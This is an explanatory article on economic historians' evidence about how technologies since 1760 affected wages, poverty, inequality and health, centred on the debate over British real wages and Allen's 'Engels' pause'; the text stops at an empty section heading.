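# How past technologies affected wages, inequality and health

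## What is measured, and what is in dispute

Since about 1760, technologies such as the steam-powered cotton mill, piped clean water, vaccines, electricity, new crop varieties and the computer have changed how people work, what they can buy and how long they live. Economic historians study these changes by reconstructing pay, prices, incomes and death rates from the records of employers, parishes, armies and statistical offices. They disagree mostly about how soon poor people gained from a new technology and who lost from it.

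### The long-run record

There is little dispute about the long run. Bolt and van Zanden, who maintain the most widely used set of historical income estimates, estimate that world output per head rose twelve-and-a-half-fold, from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016. Both figures are in 2011 "international dollars", which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, estimates that extreme poverty fell from 76% of the world's population in 1820 to 10% in 2018. He counts people as extremely poor if they cannot afford a tiny living space, a little heating and enough food to avoid malnutrition. Roser (2018) reports in *Twice as long* that life expectancy has more than doubled in two centuries. Most of the gain has come since 1900, with the world average rising from 32 years then to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*.

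The world averages conceal very different calendars. The table sets the income estimates of Bolt and van Zanden beside the poverty rates of Moatsos.

| Region | Income per head, 1820 | 1950 | 2016 | Extreme poverty, 1820 | 1950 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $2,307 | $7,263 | $38,511 | 73% | 21% | 1% |
| Eastern Europe | $818 | $4,082 | $19,446 | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | $2,513 | $14,773 | $51,668 | 55% | 1% | 1% |
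| Latin America and Caribbean | $953 | $3,713 | $14,090 | 85% | 45% | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | $974 | $2,393 | $18,010 | 75% | 33% | 1% |
| East Asia | $1,089 | $1,122 | $15,698 | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| South and Southeast Asia | $929 | $1,070 | $6,991 | 69% | 67% | 10% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $800 | $1,323 | $3,491 | 91% | 70% | 37% |

East Asia's average income was almost the same in 1950 as in 1820, and a larger share of its people were extremely poor, even though railways, electric power and vaccines had existed elsewhere for generations. Worldwide, about 760 million people lived in extreme poverty in 1820. That number peaked at 2 billion in 1995 and was back to about 760 million in 2018, so head counts show less progress than percentages do.

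The early figures are rough. Moatsos gives his estimates for 1820 and 1870 the lowest of four quality grades in every region. His data before 1884 cover only 23% of the world's people, so he fills the gaps from regional trends. Bolt and van Zanden warn, in notes that accompany Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, that no country had full official statistics of output before 1900, and that scholars often infer early incomes from real wages and the size of towns. Errors of this kind could hardly account for a twelvefold rise, but the date when a region's poor began to gain could easily be wrong by a decade or two.

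For the present day, the choice of poverty line matters more than missing records. The United Nations' *No poverty* also puts extreme poverty at 10% in 2026, or 826 million people, but it counts people living on less than $3.00 a day. The World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3.00 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the count, according to IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily*. In *New data on global poverty*, Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan object to the Bank's method itself, because a single line ignores what basic needs cost in a given place. Moatsos calculates that this cost ranged from about $1 to $7 a day across countries in 2018.

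Progress has also slowed. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that more than half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries where extreme poverty has risen over the past ten years.

### Why a rising average leaves the question open

Over a short period, growth in average income reveals little about whether the poor became better off. The economist Clark Nardinelli illustrates this with British figures in Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*. Real income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860. The poorest 65% of the population received about 29% of all income at the start and 25% at the end, so their real income per person still rose by over 70%. Between 1790 and 1840, however, income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year, or 16% in total. If the share of the poorest 65% had fallen from 29% to 25% within those fifty years, the fall would have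 cancelled out that growth, and two generations of workers would have seen no improvement.

Averages also hide the losses of workers whose trades disappear. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, accept that the economy gained more jobs than it lost over the last two hundred years. Yet individual workers became unemployed and saw their skills lose value, and some places and families may have passed the disadvantage on to the next generation. They argue that only a long historical record lets researchers follow such losses through whole working lives. They consider the first Industrial Revolution the nearest precedent for artificial intelligence, because machines then replaced muscle and dexterity on a scale that technologists now expect for pattern recognition and routine decisions.

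### The yardsticks

The **real wage** is pay divided by a price index. De Jong's *Living Standards in a Modernizing World* gives an example from the economist Bradford DeLong. An American paid about $65 for a bicycle in 1895 and about $130 in 2000. The average worker needed 260 hours to earn that price in 1895 and 7.2 hours in 2000, which implies hourly pay of about 25 cents and $18. Pay rose 72-fold and the price twofold, so pay measured in bicycles rose 36-fold. Pay measured in sterling silver teaspoons fell, because a teaspoon took 26 hours of work to earn in 1895 and 34 in 2000. The measured change in real wages therefore depends on which goods the price index includes and how it weights them, and much of the long argument about British living standards has been about cost-of-living indexes.

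Historians also divide pay by different prices for different purposes. The *consumption wage* is pay divided by the cost of what workers buy, and it measures their standard of living. The *product wage* is pay divided by the price of what the economy produces, and it measures what labour costs employers. The two can move in opposite directions, so workers can become poorer even as labour becomes more expensive to hire. If money wages rise by 20%, workers' living costs by 25% and the price of the country's output by 10%, the consumption wage falls by 4% (1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96) while the product wage rises by 9% (1.20 ÷ 1.10 = 1.09).

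Wage series omit unemployment, unpaid work and the earnings of other family members. They also account poorly for new goods. The mobile phone went on sale in the United States in 1984 but entered the official consumer price index only fifteen years later, after most of the fall in its price. De Jong cites a rough official estimate that such omissions hid 1% of growth a year, enough to turn a sixfold rise in American living standards since 1913 into one of at least fourteenfold. The economic historians Hersh and Voth valued the gain to English consumers from earlier new goods, such as colonial tea, coffee, sugar and tobacco, at 10 to 20% of welfare by 1800, but English wage indices leave out the enslaved Africans who worked the plantations.

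The **labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land. It equals the product wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 40% while the product wage rises by 9%, a labour share of 60% falls to about 47%. Something like this happened in the early decades of British industrialisation, a period Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". The share can fall while pay rises, so a fall is evidence about who received the new income, not about whether workers were worse off. The measure also combines managers' salaries with labourers' wages, and the self-employed are hard to classify because their income is part pay and part profit. A related measure, *total factor productivity*, is the growth in output that more labour, capital or land does not explain. Economists use it as a rough gauge of technical progress.

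The **Gini coefficient** summarises inequality in one number, from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. For a population of two groups, with equal incomes inside each, it is the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of income. Nardinelli's British figures give 0.65 − 0.29 = 0.36 for 1760 and 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 for 1860. The true values were higher, because incomes also differed within each group. The Gini rose even though the poorer group's real income grew by over 70%, because it measures only how income is divided. It also doesn't show where in the distribution a change took place. For much of the period before 1980, Moatsos had only Ginis to work from, so he had to assume a standard bell-like shape for the logarithm of incomes to estimate how many people fell below the poverty line.

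**Life expectancy at birth** in a given year is the average age at which newborns would die if that year's death rates at each age applied throughout their lives. It is easily mistaken for the typical age at death. If a third of babies die at age one and everybody else lives to fifty, life expectancy is about 34, even though nobody dies at that age. A fall in infant deaths can therefore raise life expectancy sharply even if adults live no longer. Life expectancy does not measure non-fatal illness, and a national average does not show the *health gradient*, the difference in health or survival between richer and poorer people.

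**Adult height** responds to conditions in childhood. *Anthropometric History and the Measurement of Wellbeing* (Harris, 2021) describes it as a measure of net nutrition, which is what a child eats minus what disease, work and bodily upkeep use up. Infection reduces net nutrition by dulling the appetite and raising the body's need for food. Genes account for most of the difference in height between individuals, so historians use group averages. Height is useful where wage records are sparse, and it reflects harms that monetary measures miss. But height cannot be converted into income, and it does not show whether bad food, bad water or heavy labour made a generation short. Most of the surviving measurements are of men, typically soldiers, prisoners or slaves, who may differ from the population in ways that change over time (selection bias).

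### Dates and routes

At least three dates matter in measuring a technology's effects: when it was invented, when producers widely adopted it, and when poor households generally had access to it. Economists call the spread from first users to general use *diffusion*. Much of the apparent disagreement about how long effects were delayed comes from counting from different dates. If an inventor patents a machine in year 0, most mills use it by year 30, poor families commonly wear its cloth by year 50, and mill wages begin to rise in year 45, one historian can report a lag of 45 years from the patent and another a lag of 15 years from wide use in mills, even though they agree on the facts.

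Technology affects poor people as workers, as buyers and as users of public services. Workers may suffer *displacement*, when a machine takes over a task that people were paid to do, or they may find *new tasks*, work that did not exist before. The machine may also widen the *skill premium*, the extra pay that more educated or skilled workers receive. Buyers gain when goods become cheaper, provided they have money to spend. De Jong points out that the cost of smartphones has fallen as much for people in Bangladesh as for Norwegians, but people in Bangladesh can still buy far fewer of them.

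Public services can reach people with very little income, but not automatically. On United Nations averages, the poorest fifth of the population receives 21% of education spending and 18% of health spending, close to the 20% that an even division would give. It receives 32% of direct cash and near-cash transfers.

A new technology can both help and harm the same household. A hand spinner who lost her trade to the cotton mill could also buy cheaper cotton cloth, so a study of wages alone, or of prices alone, would misjudge the mill's overall effect on her.

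### The missing comparison

To measure a technology's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, since nobody can observe that. Suppose a power line reaches some towns and not others. An index of wages rises from 100 to 130 in towns with the line, and from 90 to 110 in towns still waiting for it. Comparing the towns with power before and after gives an effect of 30 points, while comparing the two groups at the end gives 20. **Difference-in-differences** subtracts the change in the waiting towns from the change in the towns with power, which gives (130 − 100) − (110 − 90) = 10 points. The other 20 points of the rise in towns with power would presumably have come anyway.

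The method assumes that, without the line, wages in both groups would have risen by the same amount. If the power company picked towns that were already booming, some of the 10 points are due to the boom. Researchers usually check whether wages in the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the line arrived. Similar changes make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

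One way around the problem of the company's choice is to use an **instrumental variable**, which changes a town's chance of getting the technology but has no other effect on wages. Suppose engineers build first across flat ground because it costs less, so 60% of flat towns have power, compared with 20% of hilly ones. Wages average 108 in flat towns and 104 in hilly ones. Dividing the 4-point difference in wages by the 40-percentage-point difference in access (4 ÷ 0.4) again gives an effect of 10. This estimate is wrong if flat ground raises wages in another way, such as through better farmland or easier roads. Even when the estimate is right, it applies only to towns whose access depended on the terrain.

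Both methods compare places within one economy, so they miss effects that all the places share. If electricity makes goods cheaper in every town, a comparison between towns will not detect it. And if factories with electricity take customers from factories without it in other towns, the comparison counts that transfer as a gain.

Historians cannot compare early industrial Britain as a whole with an otherwise identical country that had not yet adopted the machines. Nardinelli notes in his Econlib entry that the years of slow wage growth before 1820 were also years of war, bad harvests and rapid population growth. Historians who accept the same wage series can therefore still disagree about whether the machines held wages down or kept them from falling.

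## How fast real wages rose in industrialising Britain

Recent estimates of the rise in British real wages between 1780 and 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%. That is about 0.2% to 0.6% a year, which is slow growth even on the highest estimate.

In the early nineteenth century, the poet Robert Southey and the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay were already disputing whether industrialisation had made workers better off (Koot 2012, *The Standard of Living debate and Britain’s industrial revolution*). By the 1950s historians had split into "optimists", such as T. S. Ashton and R. M. Hartwell, who argued that most workers had gained, and "pessimists", such as Eric Hobsbawm, who argued that they had not. They disagreed about diet and unemployment as well as pay, partly because they had no wage series that covered most of the workforce.

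### Pay, prices and the basket

Historians estimate yearly real incomes from money wages, the prices of a basket of goods, and the number of days worked. The same wage and price records can give very different results depending on the basket and the number of days. Suppose a labourer's day wage rises by 25%, from 16 to 20 pence, while food becomes 20% more expensive and cloth 40% cheaper. If food makes up 90% of the basket and cloth 10%, living costs rise by 14% and a day's wage buys 10% more. If the split is 70% and 30%, living costs rise by only 2% and a day's wage buys 23% more. If the labourer also goes from working 250 days a year to 300, his yearly income buys 32% more with the first basket and 47% more with the second.

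The economists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson produced the most influential optimistic series in 1983. They collected the full-time earnings of adult men in eighteen occupations, from farm labourers to clerks, and divided them by a new price index. According to Koot's summary, real earnings rose between 1781 and 1851 by 64% for farm labourers, 99% for all manual workers and 155% for all workers together, mostly after 1820. Much of the gain came from falling prices. In their index, prices rose by 72.5% between 1788–92 and 1809–15, then fell by 27.3% by 1820–26 and by another 26% by 1846–50. A man whose money wage stayed at its 1809–15 level could have bought 86% more by 1846–50.

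Charles Feinstein thought this fall in prices was far too steep. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), he built a new index from twelve foods, plus beer, coal, candles, clothing, footwear and rent. He changed the weights, added goods such as potatoes, milk, cheese and oatmeal, and used new series for clothing and rent. His prices fell by 37% between 1810–14 and 1849–51, compared with 51% in the Lindert and Williamson index. With the same money wages, the older index therefore gives a mid-century real wage 29% higher than Feinstein's.

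Feinstein also used broader pay data, covering women as well as men in more than twenty occupations or industries that employed about 80% of wage earners. He left out white-collar workers. By his figures, wages barely kept ahead of prices until 1815 and then rose slowly, with large, lasting gains only from the late 1850s. He concluded that most workers had endured "almost a century of hard toil with little or no advance". Lindert and Williamson had already cut their estimate of the gain between 1819 and 1859 from 84% to 62%.

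Gregory Clark (2005) revived the optimists' case in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*. Using building workers' wages, Clark found no trend in real pay before 1800 and a quick rise afterwards. According to Emma Griffin (2018), in *Diets, Hunger and Living Standards During the British Industrial Revolution*, Clark's series rose by 50% for farm labourers and 70% for building craftsmen between the 1800s and the 1850s, nearly double the increase Feinstein found.

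In *Pessimism Preserved*, Robert Allen (2007) tried to explain the gap by comparing the sources for each component of the two price indexes. He then built a third index from what he judged to be the best parts of both. He accepted some of Clark's changes but thought that many others had made the index worse. The new index was much closer to Feinstein's, and so was the resulting growth in real wages. Because Allen kept Feinstein's money wages, the difference between Feinstein's 12% and Allen's 18% is due entirely to the change of price index.

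The estimates also use different pay data. Clark relied on day wages. *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* builds a national earnings series on his farm wages and needs some bold assumptions to cover other workers. It sets women's total earnings at 25% of men's in every year, because half as many women as men listed an occupation in the censuses of 1851 and 1861, and they earned about half as much. The series correlates well with Feinstein's broader wage index for 1820 to 1869, which suggests that it captures the ups and downs in earnings, but two correlated series can still grow at different rates.

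*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) gives a fourth estimate, based on yearly pay. The table compares it with the other three, using the growth rates listed in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Record of pay | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | about 12% | Earnings of male and female manual workers | Feinstein's index |
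| Allen's revision | 18% | Feinstein's earnings | Allen's index |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Yearly pay of unskilled men on annual contracts | Cost of a fixed basket designed by Allen |
| Clark | 46.5% | Day wages, chiefly in farming and building | Clark's index |

Crafts uses the Feinstein and Allen figures. He says in a footnote that he sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf, but he gives no argument for this view.

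The end date matters almost as much as the choice of series. Feinstein found that earnings fell back in the depression of 1838–42, so a comparison that stops in 1840 ends during that slump. Griffin points out that Feinstein's figures, before any allowance for unemployment, show a rise of just under 40% between 1780 and 1850. Including the 1840s makes it harder to argue that wages stagnated.

A fixed basket of goods also usually overstates the rise in living costs, and so understates the growth of real wages, because people tend to buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. Allen's "respectability" basket contains fixed quantities of food, linen, fuel, lighting and housing, enough for a decent but plain life. The Economic History Society's *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869* argues that industrialisation moved household spending away from this basket,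 and it favours a chained index, which updates the weights from one period to the next. The size of the error in these decades depends on how much poor families could change what they bought, since a farm labourer who spent half his income on bread had little scope to buy more cotton when it became cheap.

### Days worked in a year

Most surviving wage records give pay by the day. To turn a day rate into a yearly income, historians have usually multiplied it by 250, which is a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Direct evidence is thin, but it suggests that the number of days worked varied widely. Some medieval records point to a year of only 165 days, while Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates for the Industrial Revolution go as high as 330. If a labourer worked 330 days, his yearly income was about a third higher than the standard calculation gives.

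Humphries and Weisdorf avoided the multiplication by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men who worked for a yearly wage in England between 1260 and 1850. The payments come from estate and farm accounts, diaries, memoirs and similar records. They left out London, where pay and prices were unusually high, and also men with special training or managerial duties. They adjusted statistically for region and type of work so that a decade with many northern records, for example, would not distort the trend.

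Workers hired by the year commonly received board and lodging as well as cash, and few records give its value. Humphries and Weisdorf valued it at the cost of Allen's respectability basket, which provides 2,500 calories a day. They compared this with cases in which an employer paid cash in place of food and a bed, and the two matched fairly well, though the basket usually cost slightly less. The assumption matters less for the factory age than for the Middle Ages, because cash had grown to about 70% of total pay by 1850.

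Humphries and Weisdorf's series can also be used to estimate the length of the working year. If a man on an annual contract receives 300 shillings in cash and keep, and a day labourer earns one shilling a day, the labourer has to work 300 days to match him. Using Clark's day rates for this calculation, they found that the working year grew from under 150 days in the medieval period to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Yearly incomes rose from about 1600 with few interruptions, the worst of them during the wars with France in the 1790s. Estimates that multiply day rates by a constant 250 days show a long plateau over much of the same period. Both findings can be true, since a day's pay may have bought about as much as before while people worked more days.

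Much of this lengthening came before 1780, so it affects estimates of wage growth in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries more than the figures in the table. For 1780 to 1840, annual contracts show a smaller rise in real wages than Clark's day wages do.

The calculation assumes that day labourers and annual workers earned the same over a year, on the grounds that if one kind of contract had paid better, workers would have moved into it and employers would have avoided it until the gap closed. To test the effect of a lasting gap, Humphries and Weisdorf assumed that annual workers made up about 16% of unskilled wage earners by the 1850s and that day labourers earned 5% more than they did. Average income then comes to 0.16 + (0.84 × 1.05) = 1.04 times the annual worker's income, which hardly alters the trend.

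The test covers only the case in which day labourers did better. If irregular work left them 20% worse off, average income would be 0.16 + (0.84 × 0.80) = 0.83 times the annual worker's, and the implied working year would also be too long. By the nineteenth century the series describes a small minority with secure jobs, which seems a more serious weakness than how it values their meals.

Even if the longer year is real, it is hard to say what it did for welfare. A man who raises his income by 20% by working 300 days instead of 250 earns the same per day as before and loses fifty days of rest. The historian Jan de Vries thinks people chose this. In his account of an "industrious revolution", families gave up leisure to buy attractive new goods. On that view they were better off, though by less than their incomes suggest. But workers may also have worked more days because they had more children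 to feed, because they had lost other ways of making a living, or because employers had gained more power over them. In that case some of the extra income only made up for a loss elsewhere. Humphries and Weisdorf call this "the key unanswered question".

### From a man's wage to a family's living

Feinstein started from full-time wages and made a series of deductions. In Koot's account, he put average unemployment at about 5% from 1770 to 1815 and about 8% from then until the 1850s. After allowing for it, he found that real weekly earnings rose by less than 30% between 1778–82 and 1853–57. He then took off about 10% because the number of dependants per worker rose from 2.61 in 1771 to 3.06 in 1821 and stayed near that level until the 1860s. He deducted perhaps another 3 to 8% for worse living conditions in the growing towns. Parliament's reform of poor relief in 1834 cut payments by about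 40%, which cost workers roughly 2% of average income. Feinstein also included Ireland, which Lindert and Williamson had excluded and which lowered the average for the United Kingdom until the mid-1830s.

After these deductions, the average working-class family was only 10 to 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Some of the deductions are little more than informed guesses, especially the one for urban life. Lindert and Williamson had judged the effect of urban life by looking at where people moved. Unskilled metal and cotton workers in Manchester earned about 65% more than labourers in healthier East Anglia, and many people left the countryside for the industrial towns despite the dirt and crowding. After making their own allowances for unemployment, migration and town life, Lindert and Williamson still found gains of over 60% for farm labourers and over 86% for manual workers.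 The deductions did not settle the dispute, because most of the gap between the two sides' estimates came from their wage and price figures.

Feinstein counts wives and children mainly as dependants, but many of them had to earn money too. By Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, an unskilled man's yearly income could not support a wife and three children at Allen's respectable standard until the nineteenth century. Historians disagree about how well women and children were paid. *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen 2013), a reply to criticism from Humphries, presents evidence that they shared in Britain's high wages.

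Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf (2020), in *Life-Cycle Living Standards of Intact and Disrupted English Working Families, 1260-1850*, tried to follow a whole family from youth to old age. They used the annual wages of men and single women, the day wages of married women, and the wages of children. In their model, a couple work full time from the age of fifteen, save what they can, and marry at twenty-five. They have three children, five years apart. The wife works for wages one day a week until she is forty-five and two days a week for the next twenty years. Women earned roughly half a man's daily pay, so if her husband worked six days a week, her wages would add about 8% to his income when she worked one day a week and about 17% when she worked two.

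Each adult in the model needs one respectability basket and each child half a basket, so the family needs three and a half when all the children are at home. From about 1700 the couple could manage without sending the children to work if they had saved before marriage. By about 1850 two young people in full-time work could save the value of almost five baskets a year. These savings are realistic, since a couple in the model saves about £20 over ten years in the 1780s, somewhat less than the £27 to £60 that the historian Ann Kussmaul reports for two young farm servants.

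Horrell and colleagues acknowledge that this family "led a charmed life". Both parents live to seventy-five, neither is ever out of work, and the births are conveniently spaced. If all English families had lived like this, child labour and spending on poor relief would not have soared as they did in the decades around 1800. Horrell and colleagues therefore reran the model with the recorded births of 6,172 families of unskilled men, taken from reconstructions of English families since the sixteenth century. Large families in these records had between five and eleven births.

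They also removed the father's income. In one version he dies or leaves at thirty-five, and in another he stays at home but earns nothing. His wife works full time in both. The second version is worse for the family's budget, because the family still has to feed him and the couple keeps having children.

The results differ sharply by type of family. In the later published version, *Beyond the male breadwinner*, Horrell, Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that small, intact families enjoyed high and rising living standards after 1700, while large or broken families depended on child labour and poor relief until about 1830. An average over both groups would describe neither well. The families in the study were mostly rural, which leaves open how people fared in the places where the machines were.

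### Farm families and factory families

Emma Griffin objects that economic historians have accepted the pessimistic view too readily. She argues that the wage series support it less firmly than their compilers claim, and that national averages hide large differences between regions, occupations and members of the same household. Griffin went back to family budgets that reformers and officials had collected, 187 from the 1790s and 199 from 1825 to 1852. The table gives her figures for the 1830s and 1840s in shillings (s) and pence (d), with twelve pence to the shilling.

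| | Farm families | Mining families | Factory families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's average weekly wage | 10s | 16s | 18s 6d |
| Average weekly family income | 11s 6d | 29s | over 33s |
| Children's share of family earnings | 10–15% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Share of income spent on food | 75% | 58% | 60% |
| Share of income spent on bread | 55.5% | about 25% | 23% |

A few large families with many earners raise the industrial averages, but the median income in both mining and manufacturing was still 23s, double the farm figure. Industrial families spent the extra money on meat, cheese, butter, potatoes, sugar and coffee. Farm families lived much as they had in the 1790s, when food had also taken 75% of their income and bread 52.5%.

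Griffin uses the same evidence against one of Feinstein's calculations. For the cotton industry, Feinstein averaged the wages of men, women and children. This gave a figure of 11.4s a week, close to a farm labourer's pay, although men earned 24s. If a father earns 24s, a grown daughter 8s and a young son 5s, their average wage is about 12s, but the family lives on 37s. The average fairly represents what a typical cotton worker earned, but it is a poor guide to how cotton families lived, and Griffin is right that this matters more in a debate about living standards.

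She sets out the weaknesses of her budgets at length. The investigators did not draw samples, often went out in response to a crisis, and never systematically interviewed hand-loom weavers, craftsmen or single parents. There are few budgets for industrial families before the 1840s, so they can't show when the advantage over farm families appeared. The budgets are strong evidence of a gap between the two groups, but much weaker evidence of a rise over time. The gap is compatible with Feinstein's low national average if farm labourers gained almost nothing while a growing number of industrial families gained a good deal.

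The higher family incomes also depended on children, who started work as young as six or seven. As with the longer working year, income measures include the children's earnings but not what they lost by working.

Griffin read 341 working-class autobiographies to cover people whom the investigators missed, and noted every writer who recalled going hungry before 1850. Of the writers from farm families, 42% recalled hunger, as did 46% of those whose families lived by cottage industry, usually hand-loom weaving, compared with 18% of those from factory and mining families. These are minimum figures, since some writers may have gone hungry without mentioning it.

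The causes of hunger differed too. In farming areas, children went hungry mostly because their parents earned too little or one of them had died. Those reasons explain only three of the fifteen cases in the factory and mining districts. Drinking, usually by the father, caused seven, and most of the rest involved a parent who had deserted the family, gone to prison or failed to provide meals. Griffin calculates that only 4% of the writers from the industrial districts would have gone hungry if the adults in those twelve cases had provided for their families.

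## Why British wages lagged behind output, and who received the difference

Slow growth in real wages does not prove that employers gained at workers' expense, because output may have grown slowly too. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared real wages with output per worker in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46% and the real wage only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and the real wage 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

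In figures for shorter periods, most of the pause comes after 1800. From 1760 to 1800 real wages grew by 0.39% a year, slightly faster than output per worker at 0.26%. From 1800 to 1830 output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow at all. From 1830 to 1860 real wages grew by 0.86% a year, still more slowly than output per worker at 1.12%. After 1860 wages grew faster than output.

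To find out who received the rest, Allen estimated total wages by multiplying the average wage by the number of workers, and total rents by multiplying the rent of land by the area farmed. He counted the remainder of national income as profit. By this method, labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to its old level around 1900. The share of profits rose from 20% to over 40%, while the share of land rents gradually shrank. The yearly return on capital, before depreciation, rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to 15% in the early nineteenth and more than 20% by the middle of the century.

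Allen calculates profit as a remainder, so any error in his figures for wages or output also affects his figure for profit. If he underestimated the wage bill, for example, he overestimated profits. Surviving business accounts give his profit rates some support. They imply returns of 9–13% after depreciation in the cotton industry around 1800, and 12–16% on all business capital in wool and worsted firms in the 1850s. About half of the wool and worsted firms' capital was trade credit, so Allen estimates that they earned over 20% on buildings and machines.

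### How capital shortage could hold wages down

The classical economists expected wages to stay low. Malthus and Ricardo thought population would grow whenever incomes rose, until wages fell back to subsistence, while Marx thought machines would reduce the demand for workers. Allen wanted a model that could test both ideas and explain why wages eventually took off.

In Allen's model, better technology makes each worker more productive, but only if there is enough capital to match. This technical progress accelerated from 0.4% a year in 1770–1801 to 1.3% in 1801–1830. Allen found that capital and labour were poor substitutes, so a given amount of capital could not easily support the more productive workforce. He estimates that the *elasticity of substitution* in 1810 was about 0.2, meaning that if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more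 capital per worker. He gives two reasons for this: each new job in a growing town required a certain amount of housing and infrastructure, and most trades still had only one practical way of making their goods.

In a simplified version with two inputs, capital initially receives 25% of income and labour 75%. New methods make each worker potentially 20% more productive, but the capital stock grows by only 10%. With an elasticity of 0.2, output per worker rises by 17%, wages by 6% and the rate of profit by 37%. Capital's share rises to 32%. If the capital stock then catches up, growing by 20% in total, output per worker and wages are both 20% higher than at the start, and the profit rate returns to its original level. In Britain, however, productivity kept growing, and the profit rate levelled off instead of falling back.

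Capital catches up in the model because profits pay for investment. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers, on average, saved nothing, so Allen assumed that all saving came from capitalists and landlords. He estimated the following relationship:

investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

With his income shares, this gives an investment rate of 7.6% in 1800 and 9.3% in 1840. The modelled rate rose because income moved from workers, who saved none of it, to capitalists, who saved about a fifth. The recorded rate rose further, from about 6% in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s, probably because canal and railway building brought bursts of investment that the model does not explain.

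Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because profits had to rise to pay for the new capital. This conclusion depends on his assumption about saving. If better-paid workers had saved some of their extra pay, for example in savings banks, the economy could have financed the same investment with a smaller shift of income towards profits.

Allen then reran the model with one cause removed at a time. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth, wages rose almost in step with output, because capitalists had fewer new workers to equip. Yet population grew as quickly after 1860 as before, and wages rose anyway. Allen therefore thinks Malthus and Marx each identified a necessary condition for the pause but overlooked the later growth of capital.

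Allen's model reproduces the timing of the pause well, even though he did not build that timing into it. He fitted the model to a labour share of 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so it can explain how the share might have fallen but is not evidence that it did.

### Crafts's recalculation

Crafts disputes the fall itself. He first corrects the best-known comparison, in which output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while wages rose 12%. The method Allen describes gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and the 12% wage figure is Feinstein's, whereas Allen's own is 18%. These corrections reduce the gap from 34 percentage points to 21.

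His main objection concerns prices. Allen used the consumption wage, but labour's share depends on the product wage. Allen had no suitable yearly index of output prices, but Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one in 2015. Crafts used it in this formula:

LSₜ = LS₀ × [(w/p)ₜ ÷ (w/p)₀] ÷ [(Y/L)ₜ ÷ (Y/L)₀]

Here LS is labour's share, w the money wage, p the price of output, Y real output and L the number of workers. The subscript 0 marks the base year and t the year of interest.

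Crafts takes labour's share in 1800, 55.8%, from Allen's data. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 26.5% and the product wage by 34.2%, so labour's share in 1840 was 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265 = 59.2%. The consumption wage rose by only 16.3%, and using it instead gives 55.8 × 1.163 ÷ 1.265 = 51.3%. Labour's share therefore rose by more than three percentage points or fell by more than four, depending on the price index used to deflate the same money wages.

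The indexes diverged because cotton cloth and other exported manufactures became much cheaper, which lowered the price of output, while British workers spent most of their money on food. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so some of the benefit of British productivity went to foreign customers, who paid less for cloth. Workers' purchasing power could therefore lag behind output without employers taking a larger share of income.

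The table compares estimates by Crafts, Allen and Clark of labour's and capital's percentage shares of national income, all as reported by Crafts.

| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Labour, Clark | Capital, Allen | Capital, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 1820 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 38.5 | 28.3 |
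| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 31.3 |

On Crafts's figures, capital's share of national income rose by 14 percentage points between 1770 and 1860. The share going to land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%, and labour's share fell by less than one point. He calls this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche", from old money to new. The profit rate rose from 9.8% to 16.9%, a smaller increase than Allen had estimated.

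Labour's share rose if measured from 1800, but measured from 1770 it dipped and then recovered. It dipped because the product wage grew by only 4% between 1770 and 1800, while output per worker grew by 14%. Crafts therefore thinks that if the name "Engels' pause" fits any period, it fits the late eighteenth century, before steam power was important.

His 2020 working paper has two slips. It gives the rise in product wages from 1780 to 1850 as 65.3%, but his index starts from 1770. The rise from 1780 was 70%, compared with 48% for output per worker. His formula and index numbers also put labour's share in 1860 at 62.1%, not the printed 60.2%. That would lower capital's share to 29.4%. Both corrections slightly strengthen his case.

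Allen had anticipated part of the objection by also calculating labour's share entirely in current money, which requires no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. This calculation used Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's older estimates of national income in pounds, with some revisions. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of the economy in money terms, and Crafts's case depends on the newer estimates being better.

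### What the social tables add

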